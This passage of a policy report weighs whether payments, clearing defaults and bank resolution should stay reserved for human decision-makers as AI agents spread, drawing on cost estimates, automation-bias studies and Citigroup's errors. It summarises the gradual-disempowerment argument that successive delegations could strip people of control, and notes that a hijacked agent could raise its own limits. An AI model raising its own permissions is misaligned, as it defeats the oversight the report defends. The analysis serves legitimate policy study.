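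Financial work resembles the second kind of task. A treasurer deciding which payments to delay has to keep in mind who owes what, what is likely to arrive and which figures look wrong. The Polish and Norwegian doctors also kept performing colonoscopies throughout, whereas a bank that handed its payment queue to an agent might have nobody managing one for years. If 10% of the staff left each year, fewer than half of those who had done the job would remain after seven years, and their replacements would never have learned it. These reasons to expect a larger loss in finance are inferences from other fields, not measurements.

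### Drills and a tested fallback

Reserving functions for people would not preserve these skills very well. If only the chief risk officer of a central counterparty may declare a default, and no member defaults for ten years, she gets no practice. Handling payment exceptions would provide daily practice, but reserving all of them would keep people on routine work mainly to train them for an emergency.

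Drills are a cheaper way to practise. A bank could switch off its payments agent on four working days a year and have staff do the work by hand, leaving the agent to do it on the other 98% of working days. The bank could also copy the Norwegian trial's design by recording how well employees handle exceptions before it introduces the agent, then testing them without it at intervals. If their results fell, it could hold more drills.

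Clearing offers a good precedent for rehearsal. When Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, the clearing house LCH had to deal with Lehman's $9 trillion portfolio of interest rate swaps, which are contracts to exchange interest payments. LCH had rehearsed such a default with its members. Traders on loan from member banks helped it hedge and auction the portfolio within about three weeks, and the margin Lehman had posted covered the losses.

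But those traders priced swaps every day in their jobs. If AI took over that work at every member bank, LCH could hold the same drills and still have far fewer skilled people to call on. Drills also tend to be calmer than real emergencies, especially if staff know the date. Drills can probably maintain a skill, but new employees would first need to acquire it by doing the work themselves for a period.

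A manual fallback, meaning a way for people to carry on without the AI, depends as much on keeping the older software as on keeping staff's skills. Suppose a bank sends 20,000 payments a day, of which 1% are exceptions. If its fixed-rule software still handles the rest, staff have to deal with 200 payments, which at ten minutes each is a day's work for about four people. If the bank has replaced that software with AI as well, staff must check all 20,000, which would take more than 80 people even at two minutes each.

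In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from scratch. She also asks whether one institution should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption, as in a programme that Ukraine's banks launched in 2022. She raises these questions mainly because of cyberattacks and does not propose rules. She also calls it unrealistic to rely on human approval for everything that agents do. Her position is close to the view that people need a way to recover, whether or not they make the decisions in normal times.

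The Binance theft supports this view more clearly than it supports reservation. Greig reports that the exchange lost valuable time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorisations. It had people with the authority to stop the transfers, but no procedure ready. An untested fallback may fail in the same way, so supervisors would need to see the results of a drill with the AI switched off before accepting that a firm has a working fallback.

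The loss of skill is therefore an argument for a tested manual fallback and does not by itself justify reservation.

### Many sensible delegations

The third worry is about who directs money in the long run. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of society without any AI seizing power. Economies and governments serve people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions need people less and have less reason to serve them. Competition pushes each institution to delegate more. A loss of influence in one area also spreads to others, since money buys political influence and political decisions shape markets. The paper argues that the loss could eventually become irreversible.

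The argument might apply to finance as follows. A bank lets an AI agent manage its cash, then approve small loans, and later decide how much to lend to each industry. Every step saves money, and the agent performs well in tests. After some years, nobody at the bank chooses which industries receive credit, although its directors never discussed whether that was a good idea. If most banks do the same, AI systems largely determine which companies can grow.

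The change would come mainly from people's own choices. Suppose AI-run funds hold 10% of all invested money and earn 7% a year, while funds run by people earn 5%. The AI-run funds would take about 116 years to reach half of the total if nobody moved money, but only about six if clients moved a tenth of the money in human-run funds to them each year. Clients could in principle stop moving their money, but each client who moves it gets the higher return and bears almost none of the harm from the overall shift.

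People can delegate a choice and still keep control of it. Index fund owners let a formula choose their shares, but they can still sell the fund and spend the money. An owner loses effective control when she can no longer tell whether the AI is serving her, or when every alternative works the same way. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is conceptual and does not establish how likely this is. The process is at most at an early stage in UK finance, since only two of the 105 firms in the 2026 survey had given agents broad autonomy.

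Even if the worry is justified, reserving a few functions may do little about it. A list limited to very large payments, defaults and failing banks would leave AI in charge of ordinary lending and investment, which determine where most resources go. The officials who kept the reserved powers might also depend on AI for everything they knew about the economy. Kulveit and colleagues list mandatory human oversight of critical decisions as a possible response, but they also list broader ones, such as taxing the revenue AI generates.

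Reservation is more useful here if it covers decisions about delegation. A bank's board could reserve the power to give an agent new permissions, raise its limits or withdraw its authority. These decisions are infrequent, can usually wait for a meeting and affect everything the agent does later. Security is another reason to reserve them, because limits would be effectively useless against a hijacked agent that could raise them itself.

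A board might still approve every extension, since each one would look sensible. It could make this less likely by having permissions expire after a year unless it voted to renew them, and by reviewing them all together so that directors could see how much they had already handed over. If a permission expired, the work would return to people, which would be safe only if the bank had kept enough people who could do it.

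## What reservation would cost in speed, efficiency and competitiveness

Critics of reservation argue that people are slow and expensive, and that a firm or country that insists on using them will lose business to one that does not. Some of these effects are easy to estimate, but nobody has measured others, including the loss of business that critics stress most.

### How many people it would take

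If a payment system handled 200,000 payments a day and a person spent two minutes reviewing each one, the reviews would take about 6,700 hours a day, or about 950 reviewers working seven hours each. Reviewing only the largest 1% of payments would take about ten reviewers.

The volume is realistic, since CHAPS averaged 210,483 payments a day in 2025 and handled 344,099 on its busiest day on record, just after Easter 2024, according to the Bank of England. The Federal Reserve's *Fedwire® Securities Service* (2026) gives a daily average of 127,830 transfers for the system that moves US government securities. Faster Payments, which the British use for everyday bank transfers, is far larger, with 1.5 billion payments in the last quarter of 2025 (*Quarterly Statistical Report 2025 Q4*, 2026), or about 16 million a day.

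Requiring human review only for payments above a set value would avoid most of the work. Duffy and Sanders (2026) report in *Substitution between RTGS and instant payment schemes* that the 6.3% of CHAPS payments worth £1 million or more made up almost 97% of the total value in 2022. Reviewing only those payments would take about 60 people.

| Payments reviewed | Number a day | Reviewers at two minutes each |
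|---|---|---|
| Illustrative system, all payments | 200,000 | 950 |
| Illustrative system, payments of £1 million or more | 12,600 | 60 |
| Illustrative system, largest 1% | 2,000 | 10 |
| CHAPS, busiest day | 344,099 | 1,640 |
| Fedwire Securities, all transfers | 127,830 | 610 |
| Faster Payments, all payments | 16.3 million | 78,000 |

If a reviewer costs £60,000 a year to employ and works 220 days, two minutes of review costs about £1.30. This is affordable for a CHAPS payment, for which Duffy and Sanders put the Bank of England's charge to the paying bank at 42.7p and the bank's charge to its customer at around £25. For Faster Payments, the operator charges banks about 1.9p and most personal customers pay nothing, so the review would cost nearly 70 times the operator's charge.

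Two minutes is long enough to compare a payment with an invoice but not to phone the recipient. If each review took twenty minutes, the largest 1% of payments would need 95 reviewers rather than ten. Payments also arrive unevenly. Ten reviewers can check 300 payments an hour at two minutes each, so if 600 arrive between three and four o'clock, half are still waiting at four and the last is not checked until five. A bank would have to employ enough people for the busiest hour and leave some of them idle for the rest of the day.

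Longer opening hours would add to the idle time. The Bank of England has decided to start CHAPS settlement at 01:30 instead of 06:00, though banks can choose whether to take part (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). A bank that joined would need three seven-hour shifts of reviewers a day instead of two, and the first shift would probably have little to do.

### What delay costs

A short delay to a large payment costs little in interest unless it makes the payment miss a deadline. At 4% a year, £50 million earns about £3.80 a minute, so a ten-minute review costs about £38. If the review makes the payment miss the close on a Friday, the cost is three days' interest, or about £16,400.

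Delay can also tie up other banks' cash. In the earlier example, bank A owed bank B £50 million and B owed A £45 million, and settling the two together took only £5 million of A's cash. If A's payment is still awaiting approval when B's is ready, B has to find £45 million of its own cash or wait, which delays everyone expecting money from B.

The savings from CHIPS, a private American system whose software offsets large payments against one another, give a rough measure of what reservation could cost. Its operator, The Clearing House, puts them at $15.4 million a day in 2025, on payments averaging $2.014 trillion a day, according to PYMNTS's *CHIPS Payment System Gained 9% in Average Daily Value in 2025*. That is less than $8 for every $1 million. The Clearing House sells the service, so it has an interest in a high figure. Requiring human approval would lose only part of these savings, since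 most payments could still be offset once someone had approved them.

A bank can avoid much of the delay by starting the review when the customer gives the instruction, or earlier. A company buying a rival for £50 million, for example, knows the recipient and amount days in advance. Margin calls and other debts that arise during the day leave less time for review.

Missing a deadline can harm the customer as well as the bank. CHAPS is the main system for completing house purchases, and the seller of one house often needs the money to buy the next. In a chain of five sales, a ten-minute review of each payment would add 50 minutes if each review could start only when the previous payment arrived, and the last family might not get its keys that day. Most of these payments are below £1 million, so a review threshold at that level would exempt them. In securities markets, the European Union introduced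 daily penalties for late settlement in 2022. The initial rate for heavily traded shares was 0.01% of their value, or €1,000 a day on a €10 million trade.

Delay does the most harm in fraud prevention. A Faster Payments transfer reaches the recipient within seconds, and a thief can move the money on before a person has begun to review the payment. A rule that only a person may block a payment would therefore help thieves. Letting software block payments but only a person release them would avoid this problem. UK banks already have time for a person to review blocked payments, because since October 2024 they have been allowed to hold a payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. Honest customers whose payments the software blocked by mistake would have to wait for a person to release the money.

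### What AI could add to cash management

Reservation also means giving up whatever AI would have done better. The most relevant experiment is in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a Bank for International Settlements working paper by Aldasoro and Desai (2025). They asked o3, a 2025 OpenAI model with no special training in payments, to act as a bank's cash manager in three simple situations, ten times each.

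In the first scenario, the bank had $10 and two $1 payments waiting, and it might have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model held back both small payments in every run. In the second, payments of $1 and $2 were waiting, and the bank had a 90% chance of receiving $2 and a 50% chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment later. In nine of ten runs, the model sent the $1 and held the $2. In the third, the model had to decide how much cash to set aside at the start of the day, given the costs of cash, delay and late borrowing. In eight of ten runs it chose $5, which was enough to cover the first payment, and relied on money that was very likely to arrive to fund later ones.

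Aldasoro and Desai conclude that a general-purpose model can handle routine cash management, and that this could reduce operating costs. They did not measure savings or compare the model with human cash managers. Banks already use software with fixed rules for the simplest of these decisions, so the relevant saving is what an agent would save beyond that.

The model's answers were sensible but not always the best. In the second situation, the model sent $1 when it could have sent $2 at the same risk. With either amount, the bank could cover the urgent payment if the expected $2 arrived and would fall short if it did not. Aldasoro and Desai also point out that this choice was not fully optimal.

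The model's decisions also changed little as the probability of an urgent payment fell. In the first situation, it still held back both payments in all ten runs when the chance was only 0.5%, and in seven of ten when it was 0.1%. At 0.5%, holding back $2 makes sense only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment costs more than 40 times as much as delaying a dollar of an ordinary one. Aldasoro and Desai see this as prudence, and the prompt gave the model no costs to weigh. But if every bank's agent held back payments on such slim chances, the banks would all be waiting for one another's money. The experiment could not test for this because it ran one agent at a time.

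In a further test, an agent filled in an online form about similar situations. When a question described unusual instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million, the agent tended to ask for human intervention. Aldasoro and Desai favour keeping a person involved in high-stakes decisions, so their results support automating the routine work more than they count against reservation.

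Newer models are much more capable than o3 and would probably do better. Evidence of the financial benefit has not kept up with these improvements. According to Payment Expert (2026), an International Monetary Fund paper suggests that agents could lower costs, speed up payments and choose better routes for sending money abroad, but describes their use as experimental. *An agentic bank?* (Alexander and Xiao, 2026) warns that banks' claims about adopting AI deserve scepticism because adoption has no clear definition and there is no agreed way to measure the return.

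### Two banks

Even a bank that would rather keep people in charge may feel it has to automate to compete. In *How authorities should tackle AI challenges*, Danielsson argues that banks which deploy AI gain an immediate advantage, so their competitors have to follow and supervisors have no choice but to go along. He offers no data to support this.

In a hypothetical example, two banks each earn £10 million a year from a line of business in which people approve certain decisions. A bank that hands those decisions to AI saves £1 million. Because it is faster, it also takes £4 million of business from a rival that has not automated. But each bank that automates makes a costly accident in the shared payment system more likely, and that added risk costs each of the two banks an average of £2 million a year. The table shows each bank's earnings in millions of pounds, with bank A first.

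| | Bank B keeps people | Bank B automates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps people | 10, 10 | 4, 13 |
| Bank A automates | 13, 4 | 7, 7 |

Bank A earns more by automating, whatever bank B does. It earns £13 million instead of £10 million if B keeps people, and £7 million instead of £4 million if B automates. The same is true for B, so both automate and earn £7 million each, although each would have earned £10 million if neither had automated.

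A rule that bound both banks would leave only the top-left outcome, so neither would lose business to the other by complying. This is the main reply to Danielsson's argument, and it works whenever one authority can write and enforce the rule for all competitors. But it doesn't show that the rule is worth having. If automation added no risk, both banks would earn £11 million by automating, and the rule would cost them £1 million each. In this example, the rule benefits the banks only if each automation adds more than £500,000 a year of risk to each bank. Critics and supporters of reservation disagree mainly about how much risk each automation adds, and no one has estimated it.

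*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) reaches a similar result in a more elaborate model of investment firms. The firms adopt more AI than is best for the market as a whole, because each ignores the fragility it imposes on the others. They keep upgrading even though none earns extra returns in the end, since a firm that stopped would fall behind. This is a theoretical result about trading, where a firm can profit from being first, and speed matters less for a bank's largest payments.

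Evidence from banks does not fit well with the claim that adopting AI brings an immediate advantage. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) found that when US banks adopted generative AI, their return on equity, meaning profit as a share of shareholders' money, fell by 5.17 percentage points at smaller banks and 1.29 points at larger ones. It also found signs that adoption benefited other banks rather than taking business from them. The costs of a new technology often come before the gains, so the adopters may still gain an advantage later, but banks that wait do not seem to suffer immediately.

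A binding rule also has to be enforceable. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models a race between AI developers, finds that an agreement to slow down is harder to sustain if a rival can build a long lead before anyone notices. A bank that secretly let software approve its payments could likewise gain an advantage over its competitors before it was caught. Supervisors could catch it sooner by requiring a record of who approved each payment and when, which would show, for example, if an employee appeared to approve 1,000 payments in a minute.

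### Two financial centres

The same problem is harder to solve between financial centres because no authority can impose a rule on every country. Suppose two centres each earn 100 a year from clearing and payments, and each has a reservation rule. If one centre drops the rule while the other keeps it, it attracts business worth 10 from its rival. Each centre that drops the rule also makes an international crisis more likely, and this added risk costs both centres an average of 6 a year each.

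| | Centre B keeps the rule | Centre B drops the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Centre A keeps the rule | 100, 100 | 84, 104 |
| Centre A drops the rule | 104, 84 | 88, 88 |

Both centres again drop the rule and end up worse off, but this result depends on how much business moves. A centre gains by dropping the rule only if it attracts business worth more than 6, its share of the added risk. If only 4 moved, a centre that dropped the rule while the other kept it would earn 98 instead of 100, and each would keep the rule whatever the other did.

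Supporters of reservation also argue that stability attracts business, so a centre that dropped the rule would lose clients as well as bear more risk. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, published by the UK government in July 2026, gives this some support. It reports that firms widely see the UK's regulatory framework as a major asset. But the same firms strongly prefer the present approach, which sets outcomes and applies to any technology, to new AI-specific rules such as reservation. The plan calls wider use of AI a "strategic imperative" for competitiveness but does not estimate what the UK would lose by moving more slowly. It draws heavily on talks with industry, which has an interest in lighter rules.

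Clearing has proved hard to move, even under political pressure. After the UK voted to leave the European Union in 2016, EU officials pressed for more euro derivatives to be cleared inside the bloc, and in 2024 the EU passed a law requiring many firms to keep active accounts there. LCH in London still cleared most euro interest rate swaps when the law passed. Members post less collateral when they hold offsetting contracts at one clearing house, and they lose part of that saving if they move some of the contracts elsewhere. Few seem likely to give it up because LCH required a person to declare a default.

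### Whether payments would go elsewhere

Payments move more easily than clearing, and Duffy and Sanders provide a rare measurement of how many move when a cheaper and faster route opens. In February 2022, Faster Payments raised its limit from £250,000 to £1 million, which let it compete with CHAPS for payments in that range for the first time. Duffy and Sanders used earlier data on property sales, house prices and slightly larger CHAPS payments to predict how many CHAPS payments people would have made without the change, then compared the prediction with what happened up to September 2024.

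CHAPS payments in the affected range were 10.7% to 13.7% lower than predicted. Payments by customers fell by 16% and transfers between financial institutions by 7.1%. Smaller payments within the range were more likely to move than larger ones.

This supports the critics' claim that users respond to cost and delay. But more than 85% of the payments stayed, even though Faster Payments was far cheaper. This was partly because many banks set lower limits of their own. Barclays, for example, allowed some customers to send no more than £50,000 by Faster Payments. The payments that moved remained in the UK under the same regulators. The study therefore shows that a reservation on one system could push payments to another, and that a regulator could prevent this by applying the rule to both.

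Companies could also avoid a threshold more directly, by splitting payments. Payments experts told Duffy and Sanders that companies rarely split a payment of more than £1 million to fit under the limit, because matching the parts to an invoice and screening each one costs too much. An AI agent could do the matching cheaply, so a reservation would need to add up all payments to the same recipient over a day or longer, as would a limit on an agent's own spending.

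Critics also expect activity to move to cryptocurrency. The Global Treasurer's *When the Screen Stops Deciding* argues that crypto will let AI act on its own sooner than traditional finance will, because older systems assume that a person authorises every action. The article is a pro-crypto opinion piece without data, and it exaggerates how much older systems rely on human authorisation, since most CHAPS payments already go through automatically.

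AI agents already pay for things in this way. *AgentBank* (2026) describes agents that buy data, computing and other agents' services with limited human involvement. Many of these agents use stablecoins, the type of digital currency that includes USDC. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) explains how one payment system for agents, x402, works. An agent requests something from a website, the site replies with payment instructions, the agent prepares a payment, and an intermediary checks and settles it before the site delivers.

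These are mostly purchases that no one proposes to reserve. Large institutions have less reason to switch, because they need more than a fast transfer. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* lists the evidence they need to show that the agent had authority to pay, the money was in its budget, the recipient was acceptable, and the payment followed the institution's policies and matched its records. A company that moved its £50 million payment to a stablecoin to avoid a ten-minute review would still need all this evidence. It would also take on the risk that the token lost value before the seller could exchange it, as USDC briefly did in March 2023. Card networks are also building ways for agents to pay, so crypto is not the only alternative.

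The concern about non-banks is better founded for advice than for payments. The *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* warns that people who cannot get AI advice from their bank are turning to general-purpose chatbots, which do not have to meet the same standards. It cites the Mills Review's finding that around 26% of UK adults trust such tools for financial advice. If a regulator required a human adviser for every recommendation, more people would probably ask a chatbot instead. This evidence gives little reason to expect a similar shift under a narrow reservation of functions such as settling CHAPS payments or winding up a bank, because customers cannot use a chatbot for those.

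Danielsson and Uthemann compare financial risk to a balloon, which expands elsewhere when someone squeezes one part. The comparison fits activities that have close substitutes outside the rule, such as small payments and advice, better than it fits a decision about a failing bank, which only the responsible authority has the legal power to make.

### Adoption by stealth

Danielsson expects public authorities to adopt AI for important decisions even though they have no competitors to take their business. Danielsson's *Artificial intelligence and financial stability* predicts that stealthy adoption will undermine any policy against using AI, because there may be no practical alternative. Danielsson and Uthemann describe how this could happen. Staff begin by using AI for simple, repetitive tasks. When it does them well, senior managers welcome equal or better work at a much lower cost and give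 it harder tasks. Each success builds trust, so AI can take over without anyone deciding that it should.

They also expect the pressure to come from supervised firms. A supervisor that analyses banks by hand while the banks use AI risks becoming irrelevant, much as officials who need a weekend to respond would struggle with a bank run that takes minutes. New banks with modern systems and managers who understand them are likely to adopt AI first, and older banks to follow.

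Danielsson and Uthemann's argument is a forecast. When they revised their paper in 2024, their evidence was anecdotal and suggested that most authorities used AI only for routine forecasts, basic text analysis and data processing. Use has grown since then, but a reservation would allow authorities to use AI more for analysis.

It is harder to automate a decision unnoticed when the decision is a formal act, such as a vote of the Federal Reserve Board. But a supervisor might start accepting a model's list of banks to inspect without anyone deciding that it should. This risk is a good reason to write reservations into law or a rulebook, and to name the decisions they cover, rather than rely on a general policy of caution.

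### Where competition is weak and decisions are rare

The competitive argument is weakest for the infrastructures themselves. If CHAPS or CREST required a person to approve a change to its settlement rules or the suspension of a participant, its users would have few alternatives. In the two-bank table, this would mean that no business moved from one bank to the other. A bank that automated alone would then save £1 million but bear £2 million of added risk, so it would earn £9 million instead of £10 million and have no reason to automate.

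Weak competition has a drawback, because a monopoly that imposes a slow and pointless review can pass the cost on to users who cannot switch to another provider. An infrastructure that reserves a decision should therefore publish how long its staff take and how often they change the outcome, so that users can challenge a rule that isn't working.

Reserving rare decisions for humans also requires few staff. For example, paying three senior officials at a central counterparty an extra £30,000 a year each to be on call would cost £90,000 a year in total. Reviewing all 200,000 payments a day in the earlier example would cost about £65 million a year. GFMA's objection to human oversight of every use of AI is much stronger when applied to reviewing every payment than to keeping a few officials on call.

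Delaying a decision can be expensive even if the decision is rare. Suppose a clearing member misses a margin call, and the value of its portfolio typically moves by £100 million over an eight-hour trading day. In one hour it typically moves by about £35 million, up or down. If officials take that hour to decide whether to declare a default, the central counterparty cannot hedge the portfolio in the meantime. The member's margin will usually cover any loss, but in a very volatile market it might not, and the other members could have to pay the rest.

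## Whether human approval makes financial decisions safer

These drawbacks are justified only if people catch mistakes that would otherwise get through. Every safety argument for reservation assumes that they do. Experiments and accidents at banks suggest that people often miss errors when checking a machine's work, though some kinds of check work much better than others.

### Why people miss a machine's errors

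Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lead people to miss problems the system didn't flag, or to follow its advice even when other information contradicts it. For example, if an AI labels a payment "recipient verified", an employee who would otherwise have phoned the recipient about an unfamiliar account number may approve the payment without calling.

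Psychologists studied automation bias long before modern AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 1999 study in which Linda Skitka and colleagues showed that people in a simulated cockpit cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of the same bias in AI-assisted work, including medical diagnosis. The size of the bias appears to vary with the task, the screen design and whether the person is accountable for the result.

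The bias is hard to avoid because trusting a reliable machine is usually sensible. A bank will let an AI propose payments only if the AI is rarely wrong, and the fewer errors it makes, the less often checking its proposals changes anything. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) points out that the rarity of errors makes them very difficult for overseers to detect.

People are also more likely to miss a signal as signals become rarer and the watch goes on longer, an effect that *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) calls well documented. According to *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of automation* found that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest task, watching for the unexpected, while weakening the skills they need for it.

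### One wrong payment in 10,000

Suppose an AI proposes 50,000 payments a day and five are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong payments and block 0.5% of the good ones. On an average day, they stop three wrong payments and about 250 good ones, and let two wrong payments through.

Only one in 84 of the blocked payments is wrong, so someone has to review them. If a second team does so with the same accuracy, it will release nearly all the good ones, but also an average of 1.2 of the three wrong ones.

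At £1.30 a review, as estimated earlier, the first check costs £65,000 a day. If each needless block costs £50 in staff time and delay, that adds £12,500 a day. The review therefore pays for itself only if the wrong payments it stops would have lost the bank an average of about £26,000 each. Most CHAPS payments are far smaller than that, so most mistakes would cost the bank less even if it recovered nothing.

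The assumed catch rate of 60% may also be too high, because it is hard to stay alert when errors are so rare. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each payment checks about 210 a day, and would come across a wrong one about once every ten weeks.

Now suppose the bank reviews only the 100 largest payments to new recipients, which include one of the five errors. With 20 minutes for each payment, five reviewers could do the work. If the extra time raises their catch rate to 80%, they stop an average of 0.8 wrong payments a day and block about 0.5 good ones. The bank needs other controls for the four errors among the payments they don't review, but it blocks far fewer good payments for each error it stops.

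### Experiments on people checking AI

No experiment has tested people approving an AI's payments at realistic error rates. The closest recent evidence comes from other kinds of work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had warned participants that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code.

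Participants fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. If bank employees are similar, an approver's confidence is a poor guide to whether a payment is safe.

A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These samples are small, and the 11 tasks came from six people. Overall, participants caught about the same share of hidden defects before and after seeing a visible failure. If the effect is real, a reviewer who sees one error every ten weeks would probably be less careful for most of that time.

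People are also better at spotting some errors than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions reports. Participants caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they needed to understand the reporting rules to spot. By analogy, an employee is more likely to notice a mistyped amount than a correctly completed payment that the bank should not make.

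Offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. The bonus may have been too small, or people may already have been trying their best. Participants who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, because they accepted fewer wrong figures. When participants had to supply the right figure after rejecting one, they rejected fewer, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others).

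Errors were far more common in both experiments than they would be in a bank's payments. Two-thirds of the programming tasks contained a defect, as did four of the seven emissions figures that counted towards the results. The experiments therefore probably overstate how well people find rare errors. But many participants had little at stake, and a bank employee whose job depends on the result might try harder.

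There is some evidence that professionals are less prone to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected the bias and four that did not. All four had experts doing tasks that resembled their real work. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker in the studies that also met these conditions. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it.

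Research on courts also provides evidence against a general automation bias. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews studies of judges who receive a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk. It finds no sign that judges rely on these tools too much. The first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, found no significant effect of providing one. But if judges largely ignore a tool, their decisions don't show how well they would catch its errors if they used it. Courts also hear cases one at a time, and the defendant and lawyers can object, whereas nobody argues against a payment in a queue for approval.

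Even a person who catches errors may not improve the final decision. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, because an override helps only if the person is right when the two disagree. The AI in those experiments is now several years old, and as AI improves, it will probably outperform people at more tasks.

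Policymakers have often assumed, without testing it, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the evidence did not support this assumption. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they use an algorithm. A bank could do the same by testing its approvers on payments with known errors.

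### Three errors at Citigroup

Since 2020, Citigroup, one of the largest American banks, has made three very large errors that got past its checks. People made the original mistake each time, without using AI.

| | Revlon payment, 2020 | Share sale, 2022 | Account credit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended amount | $7.8 million | $58 million | $280 |
| Mistaken amount | About $900 million sent | $444 billion entered, $1.4 billion sold | $81 trillion credited |
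| Human checks beforehand | Two people after the one who entered it | The trader's own confirmations | One person after the one who entered it |
| Who noticed | Staff doing a routine check | The trader, in a separate risk system | A third employee, from account balances |
| When | The next day | About 11 minutes after placing the order | 90 minutes after posting |

In August 2020, Citigroup was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and had to send interest to the lenders. According to the trial court's 2021 ruling, the bank's software could do this only by recording a repayment of the whole loan, with the principal going to an internal account. A contractor entered the transaction, a second contractor checked it and a Citigroup manager approved it. Redirecting the principal required filling in three fields on the screen, but all three people believed that one was enough. The software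 warned that money would leave the bank but did not state how much.

Three people had approved the transfer, and staff discovered the mistake the next day, after the money had gone. Some lenders returned their share and others refused. The trial court ruled that they could keep the money, but an appeals court overturned that decision in September 2022 (Hill, 2022, *2nd Circ. Gives Citi Win In $500M Revlon Wire Transfer Fight*). The last lenders then agreed to return their share of the outstanding $504 million, more than two years after the transfer (American Banker, *Citigroup's $900 million Revlon blunder ends with a dismissal after bank's victory*).

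The share sale of 2 May 2022 began when a trader in London typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value in dollars. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that a data feed was down, so the field the trader used to check the order's value showed minus 58 million, which was the number the trader expected apart from the minus sign. Software then listed 711 warnings in a single window, with only the first 18 visible. The trader did not read them all before overriding those that staff could override. They then clicked "OK" on a final window that gave the total as about $196 billion.

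Automatic blocks had already stopped $248 billion of the order, and other controls later stopped or suspended most of the rest. A European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes as $1.4 billion of sales went through, and those sales cost Citigroup $48 million. Human monitoring did not help. A desk covering for colleagues on leave escalated none of the 284 alerts it received, and another team emailed that desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order. The trader had noticed the error on a separate risk-measurement system, which showed a large and growing bet against European shares.

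The third error began when four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil got stuck after a sanctions check. Fintech News reports that technical staff told an employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen, which already had 15 zeros in the amount field. The employee did not delete the zeros. A second official, whose job was to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error, according to Fortune (2025). A third employee then noticed a problem with the bank's account balances.

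No money left Citigroup this time. According to *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning* (Lake, 2025), the bank said that a payment of that size could not have gone through and that its other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. Lake also reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 in 2023.

These cases are useful as evidence of which checks work, but they cannot show how often human checks fail, because the errors that approvers stop rarely make the news. The approvers looked at the instruction on the same kind of screen as the person who had entered it. The people who caught the errors in 2022 and 2024 looked instead at the effects on the bank's positions or balances. A bank could show approvers some of that information in advance, such as how much money will leave the bank and what the balance will be afterwards.

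The Revlon payment also shows why adding approvers may achieve little. If three people each miss 40% of errors independently, all three will miss only 6.4%. But if they share a false belief about how the software works, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second and third approvers will catch few that the first missed.

### What makes a human decision useful

People are likely to review a few important decisions better than a stream of small ones. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* describes a bank whose fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day. An AI agent proposes new rules for detecting fraud, and the bank's analysts must approve each rule before it takes effect. They can test a proposed rule on past transactions, but they could not test millions of individual alerts this way. The bank's fraud losses fell by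 more than 20% in a year, though nobody has shown how much the analysts' approval contributed.

The number of cases people have to review also depends on the AI. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A bank that compares only accuracy could therefore choose the system that needs more human review.

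More time probably helps reviewers find defects. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they must have spent some of the extra time on the repair itself.

Approvers also need information that does not come from the AI. EthicAI's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board, recommends that in critical cases reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's. If the two disagree, the reviewer knows to look more closely. EthicAI sells assessments of AI controls, so it has an interest in strict controls, but this advice fits the Citigroup cases well. Following it means doing the work twice, which is feasible for declaring a default but impractical for 50,000 payments.

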